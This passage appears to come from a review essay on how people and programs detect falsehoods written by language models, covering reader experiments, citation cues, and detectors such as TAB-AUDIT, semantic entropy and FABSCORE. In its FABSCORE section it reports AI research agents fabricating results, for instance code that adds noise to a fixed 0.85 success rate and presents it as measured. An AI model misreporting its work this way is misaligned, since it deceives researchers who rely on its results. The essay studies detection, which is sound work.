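| HaluEval | ChatGPT (hallucinated answers) | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.53 |

The difference was largest in FaithDial, where people wrote the answers. It nearly disappeared in HaluEval, which had the most capable model of the three, and the 75th-percentile score for story-likeness there was slightly higher for true answers than for hallucinated ones. The "true" answers in FaithDial also included generic and uncooperative replies, which may explain part of the gap, since a reply with almost no content can hardly be false or tell a story.

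Sui and colleagues also describe hallucinated answers as more coherent, but their evidence is indirect. They found that story-like answers tended to score higher on a separate measure of coherence, but they did not report the coherence of hallucinated and true answers side by side. The link between story-likeness and coherence was statistically significant because they had over 65,000 observations, but it was extremely weak. An answer's resemblance to a story explained less than 1% of the variation in coherence, by the measure they used.

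Story-likeness was a weak cue in the older material and nearly useless for ChatGPT. Current models write far more fluently than GPT-2 did, whether or not the content is true, so readers have even less reason to expect their false answers to stand out as stories.

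## How well readers spot falsehoods written by language models

Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has only the text to judge it by. Researchers have tested how well people do this, but on different tasks, and success at one implies little about success at another. In some experiments people judge whether a human or a machine wrote a text, and in others they judge whether the text is true. To spot fabrications, a reader also needs to know whether a false statement was invented or copied from a mistake elsewhere.

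Whether a text is false, whether a language model wrote it, and whether the model made up the falsehood are separate questions. Claas Relotius's reports were false, but a human wrote them. Google's AI Overview wrote a false summary about microscopic bees, but took the story from an April Fool's article. Much of what language models write is true, so a reader who correctly recognises machine writing still doesn't know whether to believe it.

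### Human or machine

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of short news texts from 1,054 people. Participants used one slider to rate whether a human or a machine had written the text, and another to rate whether the news was legitimate or fake. The machine texts came from six models, including GPT-4o and some much smaller ones. The average source ratings for human and machine texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and no model's texts stood out.

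This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 98% of the texts were written by machines. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human writing, and the true difference could be as large as a third of a standard deviation.

Some of the paper's numbers also contradict each other. If every participant judged at least five texts, as the paper states, there should be at least 5,270 judgments. The test comparing the six models implies 2,355 judgments of machine texts alone, which is more than the reported total. *Eroding the Truth-Default*, an earlier paper by the same team (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), analysed 918 judgments from 154 people, yet three of its correlations between personal traits and accuracy are identical to those in the larger study. Honest reporting errors could explain all of this, but the discrepancies make it hard to know how far to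 trust the results. The two papers also report different results for GPT-4, whose texts seemed much more human than other models' texts in the smaller study.

People who use language models a lot can be very good at recognising their writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to sort 300 nonfiction articles into human and machine writing. Five frequent users, judging by majority vote, misclassified only one article, even though some of the machine articles had been paraphrased or "humanized" to avoid detection. The readers relied heavily on particular words, but also on subtler features. Loth and colleagues' conclusion that humans cannot tell the difference is therefore too general.

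Detail may be another sign of machine writing. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a search for survey respondents who had let a language model answer for them. Human raters suspected 30 respondents. The study's automatic checks had also flagged 24 of these, along with 11 others whom the raters missed. The raters found the flagged respondents' answers more polished and more detailed. But in interviews about remembered events, detail is a sign of honesty, so a reader who confuses the two tasks could count the same detail both for and against a claim.

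None of this shows whether readers notice hallucinations. Loth and colleagues checked their machine texts against the facts so that errors would not reveal which texts a machine had written.

### Errors planted by researchers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell false answers from true ones. They showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a minor hallucination and six a major one. The researchers got the hallucinations by asking the model to invent them as part of a game. For a question whose true answer was "white", the minor hallucination was a pale violet, and the major one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies kept the colour a closely guarded secret.

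Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The last two columns of the table show how often participants gave a false answer a rating of 1 or 2.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Recognised as false, no warning | Recognised as false, warning |
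|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Participants leaned towards believing the minor hallucinations, which scored above the midpoint of 3 even with a warning. Nahar and colleagues compare the recognition rates with a chance level of 40%, because two of the five ratings counted as correct. But people who are unsure do not pick a rating at random, so the rate at which they rejected true answers is a more useful baseline. Participants gave 72% of the true answers a 4 or 5, so they rejected at most 28%. With both groups combined, they rejected 53% of the major hallucinations and 29% of the minor ones. A low rating was therefore at least 1.9 times as likely for a major hallucination as for a true answer. For minor hallucinations the ratio could be as low as 1, though it was probably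 higher, since some people will have rated true answers as "unsure".

The warning made people more sceptical of false answers without making them doubt true ones. This is a little surprising, because warned participants saw the same warning beside every answer, which gave them no clue about which were false. Presumably it prompted them to use what they already knew. The effect was small, explaining only 1–2% of the variation in ratings of hallucinated answers. Warned participants also clicked "dislike" more often on false answers, but they were no less willing to like or share them.

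Warnings may do more harm on politics and other polarising topics, which Nahar and colleagues left out of their experiment. They cite a study in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news.

A follow-up study, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), tested whether web search helps readers spot falsehoods. Its 560 participants each rated nine answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three fixed Google results for each question, and a third had to search for themselves.

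| Group | True | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap in trust between true answers and minor hallucinations, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Both lowered trust in false answers by about the same amount, but only people's own searches raised trust in true ones. The quality of the results was practically the same in both groups, so it does not explain this difference. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when a model seems to be confirming its own answer.

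Even with search results, participants rated minor hallucinations above the midpoint, although about 91% of the searches had returned at least one correct answer. Some people may have skimmed the results or found a page that agreed with most of the answer and overlooked the one altered fact. Search also lowered participants' overall rating of the model from 3.55 to about 3.3, so companies may have a commercial reason not to make checking too easy.

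Without search results, the gap between true answers and minor hallucinations was 0.69 points in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second. The smaller gap may mean that newer models write more convincing falsehoods, but the researchers also changed the prompts and some of the questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The planted secret about a neon-green object in space is lurid, and a model that makes an ordinary mistake has not been told to be noticeably wrong. The researchers also excluded obscure topics, which readers would have known less about. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) argues that hallucinations produced on request inevitably differ from those in real conversations.

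Some planted errors may be harder to spot than the mistakes models make without prompting. A minor hallucination may change a single fact in an otherwise true answer, whereas a model with little information about a subject may get several things wrong. Testing people on unprompted mistakes would be the best way to find out.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge language models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and each model explained its answers. Participants read 40 of these explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so between 50% and 63% of the answers were right.

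When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, their AUC was 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o, only slightly better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

The models' own confidence was a much better guide. Steyvers and colleagues measured it from the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see, and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

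In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. Overruling the model therefore made them slightly less accurate than accepting its answer would have, though with four options they could correctly reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

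### What readers go by

When Nahar and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment why they had judged answers to be hallucinations, 71% mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of users who had come across hallucinations said poor content quality was the main giveaway.

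Such reports are limited because people can describe only the hallucinations they noticed. One user in the second study had not noticed any but couldn't rule out having been affected. Evidence from retracted papers has the same limitation. People may also be wrong about what influenced them, so experiments that change one feature of an answer at a time are more informative.

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the model's explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses had only about nine words, just enough to state an answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

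Models may give long explanations because companies train them on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed answers. If so, the training could make models more convincing without making them more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues offered this hypothesis but did not test it.

Participants also trusted an answer more if it included "I am sure" than if it included "I am not sure", even though the researchers had chosen the wording regardless of the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressed confidence can therefore be a good cue, but only if someone has made it track accuracy.

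A confident tone can also appear without new evidence. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment with two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. Participants read either the originals or versions that had passed through language models about 100 times. They trusted the processed versions more, by 0.74 points for one text and 1.18 for the other on a seven-point scale. The models had made cautious language more assertive, so a reader of the final version can't see how much doubt the original expressed.

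Citations have a similar effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw search results relevant to the answer, and others saw random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

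Ding and colleagues also recorded whether participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but the study can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already doubted the answer.

In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that adding references to AI-written search results raised trust by the same amount whether the links were valid, broken or hallucinated. The participants were a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, a much more varied group than most of these studies used. The two studies' results may differ because a random link to an unrelated subject looks wrong as soon as a reader sees the address, whereas a hallucinated reference on the right subject looks fine until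 someone tries to open it.

Li and Aral also coloured passages to show where the model was more or less certain. This lowered trust, even when some of the colours indicated high certainty. They measured people's trust in the results but not their ability to tell true statements from false ones, so the lower trust may or may not have been an improvement. But it suggests that a company that shows uncertainty honestly could lose users to one that provides footnotes instead.

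Readers don't seem to benefit much from the many more chances a conversation gives them to notice that something is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group.

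When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which models to trust. In the final conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were at least as willing to follow the model that had misled them. Models were better at arguing for true answers than for false ones only when participants were already confident in their own answer. The questions were hard (students in a preliminary test got 47% of the two-option questions right), so most participants had little knowledge to help them resist a fluent argument.

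*New sources of inaccuracy?* described the persuasiveness of hallucinations as speculative and called for evidence. These experiments provide some of that evidence. Readers trust an answer more when it is longer, confidently worded or includes citations, and a language model can give a false answer these features as easily as a true one.

None of these experiments varied how round a number was, or how well a claim fitted its story, while keeping the rest of the answer the same. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether readers use these cues to judge machine text, or whether doing so would help. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people generally take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as precise, which might make a chatbot's exact figures more convincing. But Zhang and Schwarz found that exact prices lost their influence when people believed a program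 had calculated them. A chatbot is a program that talks like a person, so either result seems possible. It would not be hard to test this by showing people the same answer with savings of 50%, 49% or 48.73%.

### Why knowledge helps

The clearest comparison of experts and laypeople comes from medicine. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write plausible but faulty answers to health questions. They gave 500 questions and answers, including some sound answers, to 30 people with medical degrees and 30 without medical training. Three people from each group judged each answer. The researchers also gave the task to language models, including GPT-4.

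About 74% of the answers in the full collection were faulty, so someone who flagged every answer would have been right that often. The table therefore averages the share of faulty answers that each group flagged and the share of sound answers that it accepted. This average equals the AUC of a yes-or-no test.

| Questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by medical experts from health articles | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
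| Asked by consumers about medicines | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Sent by the public to the US National Library of Medicine | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The experts did best on every set, but even they found the last one difficult. Its questions averaged 42 words, compared with seven or eight in the other sets, and often depended on personal circumstances. One airport worker asked when they could return to work without exposing others to shingles.

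These scores are rough. Some "hallucinations" were answers that did not address the question, such as a vague warning to be careful with hydrogen peroxide, and a reader could reasonably accept those as true. Agarwal and colleagues also report that when they validated the collection, the experts agreed almost perfectly with the intended labels, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' modest scores in the table.

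Two of the faulty answers show what experts add. One blamed allergies on fresh fruit and then recommended fresh fruit to avoid them. This contradiction is a surface cue that anyone can spot by reading carefully. The other answer attributed pneumonia mainly to cold air and said that too much dairy could contribute to it. It even gave a mechanism, claiming that milk fat causes mucus where bacteria can grow. The wording contains no sign of the error, but a doctor rejects the answer because they know what causes pneumonia. GPT-4 was better at spotting answers that contradicted themselves than answers that contradicted medical facts.

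The experts said they had used their medical knowledge and checked trusted websites, such as that of Britain's National Health Service. They were comparing the answers with facts from outside the text, much as Charles Elkan did when he asked which American company could employ so many materials scientists. So their higher scores are not evidence that training makes people better at reading surface cues.

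When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the experts' reasons along with each answer, its performance on their main measure improved by five to seven percentage points. This fits the idea that the model had lacked medical knowledge, although some of the reasons may have revealed the verdict.

In the GPT-3.5 experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated their own expertise highly were not clearly better at spotting false answers than the rest. Their AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Probably few of them were real specialists.

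There is also little sign that readers unconsciously detect errors they fail to report. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) describes an experiment that measured people's brain activity as they judged material written by a model. Their brains responded differently to hallucinated words than to other words only when they recognised the hallucination. An instinctive reaction to falsehood should also have appeared when people missed the hallucination, unless it was too weak for the equipment to measure. The researchers think recognition involves retrieving memories and may depend on whether a person has the relevant knowledge.

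### Invented or merely mistaken

All of these experiments on accuracy dealt with whether an answer was right, and none tested whether readers could tell an invented claim from a mistake that came from a source. Agarwal and colleagues asked their experts to classify the faulty answers by whether they conflicted with the question, with themselves or with known facts, but not by where the error had come from.

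A doctor who rejects the pneumonia answer still can't tell from the wording where it came from. GPT-3.5 wrote it because researchers asked for a plausible falsehood. But many people believe that cold air causes pneumonia, so a model could have learned the claim from a web page and repeated it in the same words. Only a search for the claim's source could show whether the model had invented it.

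## Programs that look for fabrication

Searching for the source of a claim by hand is slow, but programs can screen thousands of claims. Some read only the claim, as most people in these experiments did, but can measure features no reader would notice. Others check provenance, for example by running the code behind a result or looking up a cited article. Programs that read only the claim can be used on almost anything, but it is harder to tell what they have detected.

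### Scoring a table's words and its digits

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) describe a program they built to look for invented results in the tables of research papers. A language model can easily copy the headings and row labels of a typical table, but without an experiment it has to make up the numbers, so they may look odder than the words around them.

To get known fabrications, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 976 papers about natural language processing. They gave it the abstracts of real papers on related topics and told it to include tables of results, but nobody ran any experiments. For comparison, they used 1,012 papers that people had recently posted online.

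The program makes two copies of each table. One keeps the title, headings and row labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The other keeps only the numbers, digit by digit, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4". A language model then reads both copies, and the program calculates how predictable each one was:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each successive piece of text before seeing it. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model had been guessing among eight equally likely options. The mismatch between digits and words is

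mismatch = ln(1 + digit perplexity − word perplexity)

when the digits are the less predictable of the two. For perplexities of 12 and 5, it is ln 8, or 2.1. Comparing two parts of the same table cancels some irrelevant influences, such as an obscure topic. The mismatch tended to be higher in the fabricated papers.

The program also records the table's shape (such as its numbers of rows and columns) and some simple statistics about its numbers:

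| Average per table | Written by people | Invented by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
| Rows where one number is the percentage change between two others | 36% | 17% |
| Share of numbers equal to the most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| How well sorted the columns are (1 is perfectly sorted) | 0.75 | 0.81 |
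| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Researchers often report an improvement next to the two scores used to calculate it, which would explain the first two rows. GPT-4o's numbers were also tidier and rounder. Round numbers were therefore a sign of fabrication here, whereas in the insurer's odometer readings the sign was a lack of round numbers.

For each paper, the program takes each feature's median across the tables and passes the results to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The AUC was 0.987 on GPT-4o papers that were not in the training data and 0.883 on 197 papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2. Three doctoral students in computer science who judged 50 tables scored 0.66. The comparison is unfair to the students, who saw single tables out of context, while the program had trained on 1,490 labelled papers and could use every table in a paper.

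The drop from 0.987 to 0.883 matters a lot to anyone who wants few false positives. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of honest papers, the program caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers but only 22% of the GPT-5.2 papers. The likelihood ratio fell from about 17 to 4. If 2% of papers were fabricated, a flagged paper would have a 26% chance of being fabricated if the fabricators used GPT-4o, but only an 8% chance if they used GPT-5.2.

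Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler version that used only the perplexity features. They varied which model supplied the training papers and which model read the tables. Its AUC on the GPT-5.2 papers ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, and no simple rule predicted which combination would work best. An investigator who doesn't know which model wrote a suspect paper can't choose the best combination in advance.

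False positive rates may not carry over to new collections either. Huang and colleagues ran the full program on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. At a 5% false positive rate, the program would have flagged about 73 papers even if all of them were honest, but it flagged only 17. Huang and colleagues treat the 17 flags only as a list for manual review, and the flags are not evidence that any of the papers contain fabrications.

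### Fabrication or authorship

Every fabricated paper in the main comparison came from a machine, and people wrote all the real ones. The program could therefore have reached a high AUC by recognising how GPT-4o lays out a table, whether or not the numbers in it were real. The results for separate groups of features suggest that this explains much of its success:

| Features used | AUC on GPT-4o papers |
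|---|---|
| Mismatch between digits and words | 0.64–0.79 |
| Perplexity of the words | 0.84–0.85 |
| Perplexity of the digits | 0.86–0.89 |
| Statistics about the numbers | 0.95 |
| Shape of the table | 0.96 |
| Everything combined | 0.98–0.99 |

A table's shape separated the two groups almost as well as all the features together, even though it is not evidence of whether anyone measured the numbers. The mismatch, which Huang and colleagues present as their core signal, was the weakest feature in the table, weaker even than the words alone.

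Table shape could also explain some of the differences in the numbers. A column of three different numbers in random order will steadily rise or fall a third of the time, but a column of six will do so less than 0.3% of the time. In a table with only five numbers, the most common value makes up at least 20% of them. In a longer row, one number is more likely to equal the difference between two others. If GPT-4o wrote smaller tables, they would look more orderly and repetitive and contain fewer matching differences, even if the results were real.

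Programs can recognise machine writing even when fabrication isn't at issue. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared posts by nine open models with real posts on three social media platforms, and even the most advanced models' posts could still be told apart from people's. A fair test of TAB-AUDIT would add real results that a language model had put into tables and invented results that a person had typed. If a program flagged the real results and passed the invented ones, it would be detecting authorship rather than fabrication.

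*MedFabric* (2026) comes closer to separating the two questions because a language model wrote both its true and its false medical answers. The researchers had a model alter true answers while keeping most of the wording, and discarded a fabrication if another model preferred the true version. They then scored three text-reading programs by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of fabrications caught. The average F1 was 0.84 when the training and test examples came from the same mixture, but 0.53 when the programs were trained on other material and tested on the fabrications.

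The programs behind that average scored very differently. DeBERTa stayed at 0.91, while BERT and ELECTRA both fell to 0.33. If half the answers were fabricated, a program that gave every answer the same verdict would also score 0.33. A program that reads only text can therefore sometimes detect a new kind of fabrication, but good results on familiar examples don't show that it will.

### Invented patients and survey respondents

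A program can examine much more in a full dataset than in a table. In 2023 the ophthalmologists Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare had GPT-4 invent a clinical trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that the data covered 160 men and 140 women and favoured one operation, as the ophthalmologists had requested. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both operations.

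The journal *Nature* asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the file. They found that some patients' names did not match their recorded sex and that too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Patients' eye measurements before surgery also did not correlate with those after it.

In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, Wjst used a short script to find more problems. No values were missing, a surprising number of patients were 17 years old, and some had planned operations at weekends. The measure of eyesight took only five values, and the second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed. Contrary to Wjst's claim, a real dataset can be complete, because researchers sometimes remove incomplete records before sharing data. The weekend operations are harder to explain, but a program would find them only if someone had given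 it a rule about when hospitals schedule surgery.

Wjst disagreed with Wilkinson and Lu about one cue, the correlation between eyesight before and after the operation. He did not expect it to be strong, which is plausible because a transplant replaces the damaged cornea. Genuine data from the same operations could settle the question, and Wjst wished he had some for comparison. He later worked with Taloni and colleagues on the follow-up in which refined datasets failed far fewer tests.

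Newer models can reproduce the averages they are given but still have trouble with other statistics. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash generated records of patients with hip fractures from summary statistics. The real patients had an average age of 85.6, and the models' patients averaged 85.6 or 85.8. But the models did not reproduce the correlations and regression results that the researchers had left out of the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol also missed one of the averages, giving patients an average score of 4.9 for independence in daily life on admission instead of 15.9.

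Survey data invented by models have a similar weakness. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, compared such data with seven real surveys on subjects such as marriage, health and attitudes. Their benchmark, SSDataBench, covers 15 models and five kinds of pattern:

- how the answers to one question are distributed
- how two answers are related
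- how well several answers together predict an outcome
- the order of events in people's lives
- how that order is related to people's other characteristics

When the models had little information about each person, they tended to reduce the variety of real people to a few simple types. Xie and colleagues' early results suggest that training a model on this kind of data helps.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found the same tendency in four models that imitated respondents to an American survey of social attitudes and an international survey of values. In the models' answers, age, sex and similar characteristics predicted attitudes far more strongly than they do among real people, for nearly every combination of question and group. For example, a model's retired churchgoers disagree with each other much less than real ones do, and mostly hold the opinions one would expect of them. This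 resembles the narrative fit of a Relotius story, but a program can measure it by comparing the correlations in a suspect survey with those in a genuine one.

These studies tested whether simulated respondents could replace real ones. They did not measure how many fabricated surveys such a comparison would detect, or how many genuine ones it would wrongly flag. A genuine survey of an unusual group might also show strong links between background and opinion.

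### Asking the model again

When a language model made the claim, a program can also question the model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known way of doing this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. A second model groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's in Paris" count as one answer. In its simplest form, the score is

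semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. That is close to what Steyvers and colleagues got from models' internal confidence.

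Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, which is a sign of uncertainty. Uncertainty often accompanies invention, because a model that makes up a birth date will often give a different one each time. But a model may also alternate between two dates because two real documents disagree, and then neither date is invented. Entropy will be 0 if a model invents the same thing every time or consistently repeats a falsehood from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to arbitrary errors and do not expect to catch systematic ones.

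Consistent errors are also a practical problem. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues (2025) studied questions that models could normally answer correctly. Small changes to the prompt sometimes led a model to give a false answer with high certainty, and existing methods for reducing hallucinations worked less well on these answers than on others.

The method also needs access to the model and a suitable question. A reader who has only a printed claim may not know whether a model wrote it, or which one.

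### Running the code behind a paper

Research by AI systems is unusually easy to trace because the experiments are typically code that others can run. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used this in *FABSCORE* to check 144 machine-written papers. Their program gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run commands. The agent lists the paper's numerical results and figures as separate claims, then searches the code and saved logs for anything that confirms or contradicts them. If that does not settle a claim, the agent runs the experiment.

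Chen and colleagues call a claim fabricated if the code used data, ran an experiment, or produced a result different from the one in the paper. By this definition, 21.2% of the 6,978 claims were fabricated. The agent verified 50.0% and could not decide on the remaining 28.8%.

One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points. It defined this rate as the share of trials in which the system reached its goal, but the code generated the number by adding random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85. The number isn't round and its margin of error is believable for a measurement, so a reader would have no reason to suspect it without seeing the code.

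The definition is broader than the one used for fabrication so far, because it includes honest mistakes. The largest group of flagged claims, about 520, came from code in which fixed or simulated values replaced part of an experiment. Another 64 or so came from made-up data that the paper presented as real. These two groups make up about 8% of all claims. Adding the roughly 180 results that contradicted the system's own logs gives 11%, though some of those may be copying errors. In most of the rest, a real calculation produced the number but had a fault, such as a wrong formula or steps in the wrong order. A language model sorted the claims into these groups, so the counts are approximate.

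Impossible values accounted for only about 6 of the 1,479 flagged claims. Consistency tests such as GRIM would therefore have found almost none of them, even if the papers had reported everything those tests need.

Six AI researchers checked the flags in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144, or 98.6%. They could see the program's explanation for each flag, which may have made them more likely to agree. They did not search for fabrications the program had missed, because checking every claim by hand would have taken too long.

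A test of a second coding agent suggests that Claude Code, which produced the main results, missed many fabrications. On the same 30 papers, OpenAI's Codex raised 337 flags, of which the researchers confirmed 270 (80.1%). If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the papers contained at least 270 fabrications, and Claude Code found at most 53% of them. The 21.2% figure could therefore be too low by Chen and colleagues' own definition, though it is too high by a stricter one.

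The rates also varied widely between sources. Three were the automated research systems AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS. The others were accepted and rejected submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Undecided | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
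| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

About half of the flagged claims came from the 27 rejected papers, so the overall rate depends heavily on which papers Chen and colleagues included. The accepted papers had a much lower rate of flagged claims, mostly because the agent couldn't settle 68.5% of their claims. Among the claims it could settle, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones.

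Papers written by FARS, the newest system, had almost no fabrications. They would make a good test for TAB-AUDIT, since a machine wrote them but nearly all of their numbers are real.

The conference had also used language models as reviewers, so Chen and colleagues could compare them with FabScore on the same papers. FabScore flagged 1,027 claims in 38 of the submissions, and the AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of those claims. The reviewers did best on wrong or missing data (51.9%) and worst on experiments that differed from the description (10.2%). Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 63.3% pointed to contradictions within the paper and only 4.1% to a mismatch between paper and code.

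A program designed to look for fabrication in the text might have caught more than reviewers, who have other things to judge as well. But the text would not reveal that a success rate had been fixed at 0.85. *FARS* (2026) also states that current automated reviewers are not designed to detect fabricated content. The FARS team had human experts review its papers and audited the papers against the source files.

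Programs can also check text against original material when there is no code to run. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), language models rebuilt papers from an overview of the research, and a program looked for statements that contradicted the original papers. A manual check of 97 serious contradictions confirmed 96% of them. In a test on 12 papers, a longer overview cut the average hallucination count for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9.8 to 2.3, which suggests that the model had been inventing material to fill gaps.

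Code can show that a number came out of a calculation, but not that the input data came from real observations. In medical or survey research, checking the data means going back to the patients, respondents or instruments, which a program usually can't reach.

### Looking up references

A reference is the easiest kind of claim to trace because it specifies where its source should be. In *Fabricated citations* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Topaz, Roguin and Gupta checked the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Their audit is the source for the rise in fabricated citations that Badalova and Mayr reported.

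Topaz and colleagues began with 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that had an identification number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Their program retrieved the record for each number and compared its title with the one cited in the paper. It filtered out mismatches caused by errors in reading the file, and a language model removed those where authors had merely shortened or reworded the title. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated if the title was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the article existed under another number.

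The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing the program's verdicts, and 91% of its flags were right. That is impressive because the program flagged only about one reference in 24,000, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one sound reference in 270,000. In Badalova and Mayr's small test, RefChecker wrongly flagged about half of the sound references. The audit probably did better because it filtered references repeatedly and left out those that are hard to look up, such as books and websites.

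The filtering must also have missed some fabrications, and the reviewers' check could not show how many. The audit did not cover invented references without a PubMed number, so the true total is probably higher.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a much higher rate from a different sample. *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened over 4,000 publications from 2025, including books and conference papers in all subjects. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 65, only genuine ones in 22, and could not decide about 13. The 65 are about 1.6% of the whole sample, seven times the rate of one paper in 458 that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. The broader range of subjects and reference types may explain much of the difference. *Nature*'s team also counted any reference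 to a publication that did not seem to exist, which could include badly garbled references to real work.

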